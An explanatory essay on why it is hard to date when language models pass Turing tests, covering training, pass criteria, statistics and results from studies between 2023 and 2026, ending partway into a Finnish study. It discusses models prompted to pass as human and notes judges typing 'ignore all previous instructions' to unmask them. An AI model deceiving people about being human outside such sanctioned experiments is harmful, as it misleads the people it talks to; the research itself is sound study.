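# Why it is hard to predict when a language model will pass the Turing test or reach other capability milestones

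## What has to be known to date a capability milestone

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person through a text conversation. Researchers now mostly give the test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Can a company that builds these models predict whether its next one, or the one after that, will pass?

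When OpenAI's GPT-3 was new, Graham Oppy and David Dowe judged in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* that the model was not close to passing the test. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 would lead to something that could.

A capability milestone is a stated level of ability that some system reaches for the first time on some date, such as passing a Turing test or solving a given share of a set of mathematics problems. Somebody has to choose the capability threshold, the score or test result that counts as reaching the milestone. For a Turing test, the threshold is the pass criterion, a rule that the experimenter fixes before the test begins.

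### How developers make a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. To write a reply, the program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions an automatic procedure nudges the parameters so that the pieces that really came next get a higher probability. The pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions. For a text of N pieces,

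loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually stood in that position. A model that gave the right piece a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. Lower is better, though no model gets to zero on fresh text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The size of the whole effort is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the number of parameters and with the amount of text.

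Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained just continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. The developer then trains it on human ratings of its answers, or on rewards for correct solutions, until it behaves like an assistant.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and settings to draw out an ability that a model already has, without changing its parameters. For Turing tests, the important tool is the persona prompt, which tells the model what human character to play and how to write. Jones and Bergen (2026) found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that models passed with such a prompt but did not reliably pass without it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but is less sure that they can work out for themselves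 how to do so.

A model generation is the set of models a developer sells under one version number, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5. The developer picks the number, and no rule ties it to an amount of training compute or a level of ability. "The model after next" therefore refers to a position in a product line, and the developer may not have designed that model yet when the forecast is made.

### Turing's game and his forecast

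In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he found too meaningless to discuss, with a game. A judge in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern form, the judge talks to a human and a machine, both claiming to be human, and has to pick out the human.

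Turing also believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

This was a prediction about the state of computing around the year 2000. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a newer imitation game, points out that it is not the pass criterion, though people often quote it as one. Oppy and Dowe likewise say that the prediction fixes the error rate and the length of the conversation, while the test leaves both adjustable. According to Diane Proudfoot's 2024 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, several accounts nevertheless use the prediction's numbers to score the test. A judge who is right 70% of the time does a good deal better than chance, so a machine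 could fulfil Turing's prediction even if judges usually identified it.

Turing's reasoning behind the date has the same structure as many later forecasts. He started with the hardware. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favored the low end, assumed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of it, and concluded that 10⁹ would be enough for the game. He thought the machines of 1950 were already fast enough, so the remaining task was programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. The arithmetic is correct (1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion), but Turing assumed the fifty years and worked out how many programmers they would require. The calculation therefore gives no independent reason to expect success in 2000 rather than in 1980 or 2050.

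Storage of that size was common by the end of the century, but Oppy and Dowe report that the programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, had come nowhere near the standard Turing envisaged. Turing's storage figure also looks too low, at least for the method that eventually worked. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a Meta model that has since passed one version of the test, has 405 billion parameters. At the usual 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, roughly 6,500 times Turing's figure.

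Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his estimate would come from waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment. He also suspected that people would do better to build a simple "child" machine and teach it than to rely on sixty programmers. He added that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to some extent to predict its behavior. A company that trains a language model today is in much the same position.

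### What lies between a training plan and a test result

Suppose a company announces that the model after its next one will pass a Turing test in 2028. Six conditions have to hold for that to come true, and no single party controls them all. A training run has to take place in time, and it has to reach a certain loss. The model has to have the necessary abilities at that loss, and post-training and elicitation have to bring them out. The company then has to let somebody use the model, and an experimenter has to run a test whose rules the model can satisfy.

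A developer decides on its own training runs, so its managers know how many chips they have ordered, how much text they have and roughly when they mean to start. Outsiders mostly have to guess. Even the managers know only the plan, which can change because data centers open late and budgets change. The developer may not have much of a plan yet for a model two generations away.

Once a developer has planned a training run, loss is the quantity it can predict best. Its engineers train a series of small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extend the curve to the large run. Outsiders can use published scaling laws but usually lack the numbers to put into them.

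Nobody chooses which abilities will come with a given loss or knows them precisely beforehand. Loss is an average over every kind of text in the collection. A model can lower it by getting better at computer code or at the stock phrases of legal contracts, and the average doesn't separately measure how well the model can chat with a stranger for five minutes without arousing suspicion. Two models with equal loss might differ a good deal in that ability. A developer can measure it once the model exists, but that is too late to inform a forecast made two years earlier.

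The developer also controls post-training, but a forecast that reaches two generations ahead has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. The developer may also have reasons to train a model not to reach the milestone. Oppy and Dowe observe that a machine that refuses to lie would give itself away as soon as a judge asked whether it was a machine, and Jones and Bergen note that a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. A company could therefore release a model that is more capable than its predecessor but less likely to pass. The developer loses most of its control over elicitation once other people have access, because any user may find a prompt that the developer's staff never tried.

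The developer alone decides whether to release a model, when, and to whom. These decisions limit which models testers can use. When Jones and Bergen came to repeat their test with longer conversations, OpenAI had already deprecated GPT-4.5, one of the models that had passed, so they had to use GPT-5 instead.

The experimenter picks the rules of the test and recruits the judges. Turing left many of these choices open, and his own date depended on which version of the test he had in mind. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. This was later than the date he gave in 1950, but he may not have changed his mind, because the earlier prediction was for an easier test, in which the machine had to make three average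 judges in ten choose wrongly after five minutes of questioning.

Judges' performance is also hard to predict, because their idea of how a machine talks changes as they meet more machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse by voice, found that participants more familiar with AI were better at detecting it, and suggests that passing may get harder as the public gains experience. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of familiarity in text conversations, so the question remains open. Experimenters can also misjudge how hard their own tests are. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which the Finnish language and culture were expected to make imitation harder, but the model met the preregistered criterion.

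If a forecaster is 80% sure about each of the six links, and the links are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Real links are not independent (a company that trains a bigger model may also spend more on post-training), and a date can come out right because two errors cancel. Still, a forecaster can be fairly confident about every link and quite unsure about the date, and expertise in one link, such as scaling laws, does not extend to the other five.

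### Existence, demonstration and agreement

Forecasts also go wrong because "when" can refer to three different dates. A system with the ability first exists on one date, and somebody demonstrates the ability on another, usually later. People agree that the question is settled later still, if they ever do.

LLaMa-3.1-405B shows that a model can probably have an ability well before anyone demonstrates it. Meta released the model in July 2024. Jones and Bergen reported in a March 2025 preprint that it had passed a three-party Turing test, in which the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the full study in May 2026. To pass, the model needed a persona prompt, which anybody could have written in the summer of 2024. The ability was therefore probably there some eight months before anyone outside the research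 team heard of it. A forecaster who had said "by the end of 2024" would probably have been right about when the ability existed but wrong about when it was demonstrated. For someone worried about fraud by chatbots, the date that matters is when the ability first existed, but nobody can observe that date directly, because a successful test only proves that the ability was present by then.

A demonstration also covers only one version of the test, and language models have passed some versions and failed others. The text models that Jones and Bergen tested passed with a persona prompt, and the model in the Finnish test passed under that test's rules, but every voice system in *Human or Machine?* failed. A claim that "AI has passed" or "AI has not passed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version.

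Turing made a separate forecast about whether people would agree that machines think. He expected that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. A poll is about the only way to check this forecast, although the same paper opens by calling it absurd to settle the question of whether machines can think with a Gallup poll. The forecast also doesn't depend on any particular machine passing a test. Opinion could shift before one passes or stay the same afterward.

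People still disagree about whether a language model has passed the Turing test. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, told readers of *The Week* that it had happened. In 2024, Proudfoot wrote in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that no reported test had conformed to Turing's specified parameters, so every claim of a pass was moot. More trials could in principle resolve that dispute, but they would do less to answer the objection in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) that, if the test is about whether a judge can tell a machine from a human, its outcome reveals less about the machine's intelligence than about the judge's limits. Jones and Bergen, who hold that three language models have passed, suggest reading the test as a measure of humanlikeness and only indirectly of intelligence. A reader can therefore accept their result and still deny that it answers Turing's original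 question of whether machines can think.

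## How the rules of the test move the date

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) reported that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time that year. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, put the first pass in 2025. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, say it is premature to claim that language models have passed. The three groups ran different tests, so they disagree less about the machines than they seem to. Because the rules can move the date by a decade or more, a forecast that gives a year without stating the rules is incomplete.

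### Who takes part, and for how long

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and must say whether it is a human or a machine. Turing described a version of this in 1952, in which a jury questions a single contestant. A suspicious judge may call nearly everybody a machine, and a trusting judge may call nearly everybody human, so the machine's score means little until the experimenter checks how often the same judges recognize real humans. In a three-party test, the judge can compare the machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one is a machine. Jones and Bergen expect this to make the test harder for the machine to pass.

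Turing's prediction was for a five-minute test, which is short, especially when the judge has to divide the time between two conversations. The median game in Jones and Bergen's experiments had 8 messages in 4.2 minutes. When Temtsin and colleagues let judges decide when to stop, the judges took a median of 12 minutes to tell a computer from a human. The researchers also point out that a machine can use up the time in a fixed-length test by giving long replies.

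The choice of judges also affects when a model passes. Jones and Bergen recruited undergraduates and paid online participants, who made small talk in 61% of games. The most accurate judges instead said something strange to see how the partner would react, or typed known tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions". An experimenter could teach anyone these methods in a few minutes, and a bonus for correct verdicts would probably make judges try harder. Using expert judges would depart further from Turing's test, though, since he said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines. Expertise also makes no difference if the machines are weak enough. At the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) contest, a panel of academics and technology journalists identified every program, and so did four schoolboys who had only ten minutes per round.

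The difficulty of the test also depends on which people the machine competes against. An undergraduate who types one-word answers is easier to beat than someone determined to prove they are human. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) chose a much stronger opponent, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a test against a human in the top 5% who could consult experts on various topics.

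Most tests allow only text. Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from volunteers, has a question on general AI that requires a two-hour test in which participants can also send images and audio files. The question, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, also requires a system that can "reliably" pass, yet it accepts a single demonstration as enough. Some forecasters could therefore be predicting when a system will pass reliably, and others when one will first pass.

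### Pass criteria from 30% to 57%

Turing's comparison with a man imitating a woman sets no fixed score, so an experimenter has to run the man–woman game to find out how often the machine must win. Temtsin and colleagues did this with 37 groups. Judges told the man from the woman in 16 games, or 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 59%. Taken at face value, this means a machine must win about 57% of its games, rather than the 50% expected by chance. But the interval includes 50%, and the researchers concluded that their statistics alone gave no reason to prefer one benchmark over another. They recommend the man–woman benchmark because it is closer to what Turing wrote. The model they tested, GPT-4-Turbo, fooled one judge in 37, so it failed by either benchmark.

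The 2014 claim rested on a much lower threshold. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues developed, played a 13-year-old boy in five-minute conversations. The University of Reading counted a program as passing if it fooled more than 30% of the judges into thinking it was human. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that it fooled ten of the thirty. One fewer would have been exactly 30%, and the program would have failed. The organizers took the figure from Turing's 70% prediction, which they mistook for a pass criterion. The choice of character also helped, because judges could excuse gaps in a boy's knowledge that would have exposed a program posing as an adult. Veselov said the boy's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

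The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, used a stricter criterion. Its founder, the American businessman Hugh Loebner, offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges in text. The gold medal and $100,000 required a program that also sounded and looked like a person, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001). Nobody won either medal. The number of judges could be very small. Under the rules that the Loebner Prize (2005) published for the following year's contest, each of four judges spent 27 minutes with a program and a human and then divided 100 points between them, with no ties. To win silver, a program needed at least two judges to rate it above the human. If the judges decide independently and each has a 30% chance of rating the program higher, it would succeed about 35% of the time. If programs had been that good for many years under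 such rules, one would probably have won the silver medal.

A forecast that depends on one contest can also fail for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* in September 2021, two years after the last contest. It resolved the question as "ambiguous" a month later, when the median forecast from five people was July 2031.

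### Why a small study is easier to pass

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate expected if judges guessed at random. By convention, a score is significantly low if random guessing would produce a score at least that low less than 5% of the time. In a small study, luck produces low scores quite often, so a machine with a poor score may still pass.

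Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. In ten games, a machine passes by this criterion with only two wins. It needs 42 wins in 100 games, 474 in 1,000 and 4,918 in 10,000. A machine with a true win rate of 40%, which judges identify more often than not, would pass about 95% of ten-game tests and 38% of hundred-game tests, but almost no thousand-game test. (These figures treat games as independent.)

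Jones and Bergen's data contain a case like this. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games (42.1%) with the online participants. That was not significantly below chance (p = 0.09), so it counts as a pass by this criterion. If the model had the same win rate over twice as many games, p would be about 0.03 and it would fail. Goostman, which convinced ten of thirty judges, would narrowly fail (p = 0.049), but it would pass if it had convinced five of fifteen, the same proportion.

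Jones and Bergen discuss the difficulty, and as a precaution they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges identified it well above chance, so they were not just guessing. This shows that the judges could recognize a weak machine, but not that the study was large enough to detect a slight handicap in a good one. In the same experiments, GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt won significantly more than half of its games in both groups of judges. This result is stronger because a small study makes a significant difference harder to find, so a lack of games can't explain it.

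Another remedy is an equivalence test. The experimenter sets a minimum win rate beforehand, such as 45%, and passes the machine only if the data rule out a true rate below it. Anyone forecasting a pass against the 50% benchmark should consider the planned number of games as well as the percentage.

### The two-hour tests

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, bet that one will, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet against it. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans by text for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. All four candidates may invent their life histories. The judges then rank the candidates from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges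 that it is human, and its median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

Each session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules leave open how many the computer has to pass. A computer with an even chance of passing each of three independent trials has an 87.5% chance of success if it needs one pass, 50% if it needs two, and 12.5% if it needs all three. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member would have to decide how many passes are required, and that decision could determine who wins.

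In 2022, Metaculus opened the question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* The test must last at least two hours ("long"), the judges and human participants must all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails ("informed"), and they must all do their best to make the machine lose ("adversarial"). The voting rule is surprisingly lenient. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans and one machine, it passes if half of the judges pick one of the humans as the machine. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine one time in six, so the judges could do three times as well as chance and the machine would still pass. The wager has a stricter voting rule but doesn't require expert judges.

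How much harder does the length alone make these tests? A simple model gives an idea. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the main one. Suppose each reply gives the machine away with probability q, whatever came before. The chance that it survives n replies is then

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a five-minute test has 8 replies and a two-hour test has 60, a machine with a 5% chance (q) of giving itself away in each reply passes the short test 66% of the time and the long one less than 5% of the time. For an even chance of passing the long test, q has to fall to about 1.2%. Sixty replies in two hours is also slow. At the rate of Jones and Bergen's games, two hours would hold around 230 messages, and an even chance over that many replies requires a q of about 0.3%.

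Under the same model, different rules give different dates. An even chance over 8 replies requires a q of 8.3%, and extending that to 60 replies takes almost three more halvings of q. If developers halve q every year, the two milestones are about three years apart. If each halving takes three years, the gap is more than eight years. Two forecasters who agree completely about today's machines can therefore predict very different years.

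Real conversations do not follow the formula closely. Replies are not independent, because a judge who notices one odd answer will press on it, and a machine that has told a long life story has more chances to contradict itself. That makes long tests harder than the formula suggests. But a judge may also run out of ideas after twenty minutes, which makes long tests easier. Judges also overlook slips, or take a human's odd answer for a machine's. In a three-party test, the judge has to choose even after noticing no slips, so the machine can still lose.

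The limited evidence on game length is mixed. With a persona prompt, LLaMa-3.1-405B won 65% of its five-minute games with online participants. In Jones and Bergen's later fifteen-minute games it won 56%, according to Temtsin and colleagues. Different people judged the two sets of games, so some of the drop may be chance. The formula cannot explain either number, because it assumes that judges guess whenever they have spotted no slip, which would give the machine at most 50%. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of length on accuracy in their own games, but only one of their judges misidentified the computer, so they had little chance of detecting one.

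### The dates that go with each set of rules

On 25 August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for when a model would pass the long, informed, adversarial test was 10 March 2029. The middle half of the distribution ran from August 2026 to September 2033. By 17 October, 53 days later, the median had moved back 61 days to 10 May 2029, so the expected wait had not become shorter. Only one person joined the 174 forecasters in those 53 days, and many of the others may not have revisited their forecasts. The median was still 10 May 2029 on 17 November.

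Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus forecasters about the wager itself. On 30 October 2025, 525 of them gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. This fits poorly with the forecast for the long adversarial test, whose median and upper quartile imply a chance of only a little over 50% by the end of 2029. The requirement for experts explains some of the gap, and the two questions attracted different groups of forecasters. It may also matter that the wager's rules provide for a final session in 2029, whereas nobody is obliged to run the expensive experiment that would settle the other question.

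Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were much less optimistic about a "high quality" test. Their expected year on the question *AGI When?* was 2046, according to a copy of the page from 9 May 2026. One trader took "high quality" to mean hours of conversation, with AI experts as judges and people with science doctorates as the human contestants. Play-money prices are noisy, so the exact year deserves little weight.

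| Test | Length | What the machine has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Reading event | 5 minutes | Fool more than 30% of judges | Passed in June 2014 |
| Jones and Bergen's three-party test | 5 minutes | Score not significantly below 50% | Passed, reported in March 2025 |
| Loebner silver medal, 2006 rules | 27 minutes per pair | Beat a human before two of four judges | No winner by the last contest in 2019 |
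| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | 2 hours per interview | Fool two of three judges and match two of three humans in rank | 85% chance before 2030 (October 2025) |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | At least 2 hours | Rate above a fifth of the humans with half of the expert judges | Median May 2029 (November 2025) |
| "High quality" test on Manifold | 2 hours or more | Pass an adversarial test | Expected year 2046 (May 2026) |

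People call every test in this table "the Turing test". A forecaster who said in 2010 that a machine would pass by 2015 was right only under the rules in the first row.

### Have critics moved the goalposts?

People often complain that skeptics change the rules whenever a machine succeeds. Once a machine passes a five-minute test, they ask for fifteen minutes, then for two hours with experts. A chatbot enthusiast made the same complaint about the Loebner Prize in 2013. The contest's rules did change a good deal, though not always in the same direction: judges had 27 minutes for each pair in 2006, five in 2008 and 25 from 2010.

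For the two-hour tests, the complaint is wrong about the order of events. Kapor and Kurzweil published their rules in 2002, when no program was close to passing, and the Metaculus question opened in July 2022, well before Jones and Bergen reported their result. Kurzweil's behavior is the best evidence that the strict rules were not a skeptic's excuse. He stood to gain from a loose reading. Yet according to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he did not claim the bet after Goostman and expected a long period of dubious claims. In a statement that Integral Options (2014) reposted, he wrote of "the era of premature announcements" and said he still believed in the test, given the right rules.

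This defense applies only to people who committed to a specific test in advance. Someone who spoke loosely of "the Turing test" in 2020 and called for a two-hour test in 2025 has changed the standard after the fact, even if the longer test is better. A stricter test may also be wrong for a forecaster's purpose because, as Samotsvety conceded, judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become highly capable and economically valuable.

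Even written rules leave some room for argument. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to amend the rules of their 2029 wager if they find them unfair, infeasible, inconsistent, or contrary to Turing's intent, and the committee can amend them if either man is unavailable. Metaculus administrators decide whether a published test was good enough to settle their question. A forecaster who uses the wager to define the milestone is therefore also predicting, to a small extent, how three committee members will interpret rules written in 2002.

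## What Turing tests of language models have found, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have given language models several Turing tests since 2023, with widely different results. Judges mistook the machine for the human in 73% of games in one study and in one of 37 games in another. A forecaster needs to know how much of that gap comes from the models themselves, because a new generation of models would change only that part.

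### Two-party tests of GPT-4 and GPT-4o

The test with the most players was *Human or Not?*, an online game in which each player chatted for two minutes with a person or a chatbot and then guessed which it was. About 1.5 million people took part, and they identified the chatbots about 60% of the time, according to Temtsin and colleagues. The game was flawed as a Turing test because each player was both judge and contestant. People could pretend to be chatbots to mislead their partners, so a robotic answer was weaker evidence of a machine than usual.

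Jones and Bergen ran a more controlled two-party test with a five-minute limit. Online participants judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of 100 games. The test also included GPT-3.5 and ELIZA, but only GPT-4 scored above 50%. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 was about 44% to 64%, so its true rate could have been above or below 50%. When they repeated the test with undergraduates, the newer GPT-4o was judged human in 77% of 63 games. GPT-4o was probably the better imitator, even though the judges had also changed, because undergraduates were harder to fool in Jones and Bergen's later work.

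The prompts told both models to play someone "young and kind of sassy" who knew little, admitted it freely and was bad at math. Temtsin and colleagues compare this with Eugene Goostman, whose supposed age of 13 excused his mistakes. The characters are similar, but Goostman's age excused the program's inability to answer many questions, whereas GPT-4 could answer most of them and withheld answers to stay in character.

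Language models did badly in early three-party tests. Jones and Bergen report a detection rate of more than 90% for older models. In a small test that Temtsin and colleagues describe, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten seven-minute games, and the experimenter calculated that the model had a 0.98% chance of passing the Turing test. That figure is actually the probability that judges guessing at random would be right in exactly nine of ten games (10 × 0.5¹⁰). Such a low probability is a good reason to think the judges were not guessing, but it doesn't measure the model's chance of passing.

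### The three-party test of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa

For their three-party study, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge had two chat windows, wrote first in both, and could send only one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The software delayed the machine's replies based on message length, so that their speed would not reveal which contestant was the machine. Over the four rounds, each judge met GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt, one of these two models without the prompt, and a weaker baseline.

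Across 1,023 games in total, GPT-4.5 won 73% of those it played with the persona prompt and 36% of those it played without it. LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the prompt and 38% without it. GPT-4o, which played only without the prompt, won 21%, and ELIZA won 23%.

The students did better than the online participants against every system. The gap was 6 points for GPT-4.5 with a persona and 19 points for LLaMa with a persona, which was judged human in 45% of games with students and 65% with online participants. If LLaMa were equally convincing to both groups and the games were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 studies. The 45% is based on 108 games and has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%, so LLaMa met the pass criterion with the students, but they may have been able to identify it a little more often than not.

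Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with the human contestants and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The students also asked more logic and math questions. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that the researchers counted. The persona's age is probably not the main reason either. A slang-using introvert of 19 would face closer human competition among students, who averaged 21, than among online participants, who averaged 39, but the gap between the groups was even larger, at 21 points, for LLaMa without a persona.

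Whatever the cause, the same model's score with nearly the same prompt differed by 19 points depending on who was judging. To predict a test result, a developer would have to know which judges the experimenter will recruit.

### What the persona prompt changed

Jones and Bergen told even the models without the persona prompt that they were about to take part in a Turing test and that their goal was to convince the judge they were human. They also gave these models the instructions that human players received, details of the interface, and news from after the end of their training data. The persona prompt added the character and writing style of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture well and likes using slang.

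Adding the persona instructions raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18. Without them, GPT-4.5's win rate was roughly 15 points higher than GPT-4o's, so adding the instructions to GPT-4.5 made more than twice as much difference as switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 did. Without the persona, neither OpenAI model did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges.

The researchers chose the prompt by trying five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study and keeping the combinations that worked best. They then collected new games for the main study, so the selection does not inflate the 73%. But they tried only five prompts, and another might have done better. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt the models so that people cannot tell them from humans. If he is right, other experimenters should be able to find prompts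 that work about as well, or perhaps better.

Jones and Bergen argue that a pass still counts if the model has to be prompted to adopt a persona, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behavior into a model. They add that a model may fail for superficial reasons but cannot pass through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. This last argument is only partly convincing. If a judge decides by spelling and slang, a machine with the right spelling and slang can beat a real person who types in full sentences. The human contestants also had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

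### How judges decide

Few judges asked the kinds of questions Turing imagined, such as chess problems and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen found that judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. In half the games, judges asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences, and in 19% they asked whether the other party was human. Questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least useful, perhaps because models' training text contains many descriptions of both.

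Judges cited linguistic style in 27% of their explanations and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Their verdicts were most accurate when based on how a partner handled questions, such as always asking something back, or on what the partner didn't know. A partner who did not know something "that any AI should know" was usually a person. Earlier chatbots failed because they knew too little, whereas a model now has to hide most of its knowledge and guess which facts an ordinary 19-year-old wouldn't know.

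ELIZA follows simple rules and mostly turns the user's words into questions, yet it won nearly a quarter of its games. Some judges were probably careless. Others judged ELIZA human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be more polite. A judge in 1970 could not have reasoned this way, because there were no polite AI assistants to compare it with. Jones and Bergen conclude that a win rate measures how well a contestant fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI, and that results may therefore change quickly as those ideas change.

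### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short for a judge to find a weakness. In a further study, Jones and Bergen had 205 new online participants play 396 games that lasted fifteen minutes, with no option to stop early. The median game contained 44 messages across its two conversations. Both language models still passed. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59% of 150 games with the persona prompt, while LLaMa won 56% of 151 and ELIZA won 17% of 95.

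GPT-5 nevertheless won less often than its predecessor, so a forecast that the newer version would score higher would have been wrong. GPT-4.5 had won 76% of its five-minute games with online participants, 16 points more than GPT-5 won in longer games. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about three times in a thousand. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the cause could be the newer model or the longer game. LLaMa, given the same persona prompt at both lengths, had a win rate 9 points lower in the longer games, so the extra time may have had a modest effect. There were too few games for the difference between the two drops to show that GPT-5 is worse at imitating people than GPT-4.5.

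The same studies contain other, mixed evidence on length. Among the five-minute games, judges in those that ran longer were more accurate against LLaMa and less accurate against ELIZA. In the fifteen-minute games, the number of messages made no detectable difference. Temtsin and colleagues note that the judges' accuracy moved closer to 50% in the longer games and ask whether an even longer game, or one without a limit, would have ended differently.

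### Why GPT-4-Turbo failed

The strongest evidence against claims that language models have passed the Turing test comes from an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, who ran 37 games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The judge and the human contestant sat in separate rooms, practiced on the chat program beforehand, and played only once. The judge had a laptop for each contestant and ended the game by labeling one "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER". GPT-4-Turbo won one of the 37 games.

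GPT-4-Turbo's win rate in New Zealand was very low even for a poor imitator. GPT-4o, with no persona, won 21% of its games in Jones and Bergen's study. If GPT-4-Turbo's true win rate in New Zealand had also been 21%, the chance of it winning no more than one game out of 37 would have been about 0.2%. Either GPT-4-Turbo was a much worse imitator than GPT-4o, or something in the New Zealand setup made the machine easier to spot.

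The prompt may partly explain the result. Like Jones and Bergen's prompt, it gave the model a character, in this case a student at the university. But where theirs asked for slang, this one asked for "formal language" in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors and missing punctuation. Few students may write that way in a chat. The prompt also told GPT-4-Turbo to wait before answering, as a person would. A language model can't delay its own replies, so unless the surrounding software added a pause, the speed of the answers could have revealed that they came from a machine.

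Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the positive results elsewhere. Their own judges took longer than five minutes in nearly every game, but the few who decided within five minutes were all correct. This is weak evidence against their explanation, because judges who stop early are probably the ones who have already identified the machine. The fifteen-minute games are better evidence against it, because both language models still passed in those games.

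The two research groups used different models, prompts, time limits and settings. Both results could be correct, but it is not known why they differ. With two options for each of the four factors, there are sixteen possible experiments. Jones and Bergen ran one, Temtsin and colleagues ran the one that differs in all four respects, and nobody has run most of the others. An experimenter could look for the cause by changing one factor at a time, for example by using GPT-4-Turbo's prompt in the online test or giving the slang prompt to a model in the New Zealand laboratory.

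Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models, because they regard recent progress as incremental. They expect that such a test may not be worth repeating until the GPT family and similar technology have gone through several more iterations. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-4-Turbo, including GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so by that standard a repeat may already be due.

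### A failed prediction in Finland

In May 2026, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. Before collecting data, they registered a prediction that it would fail. *Cultural Competence in Context* gives four reasons for that prediction. Models see much less Finnish than English in training. Everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Finns use AI a lot and should know how it writes. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

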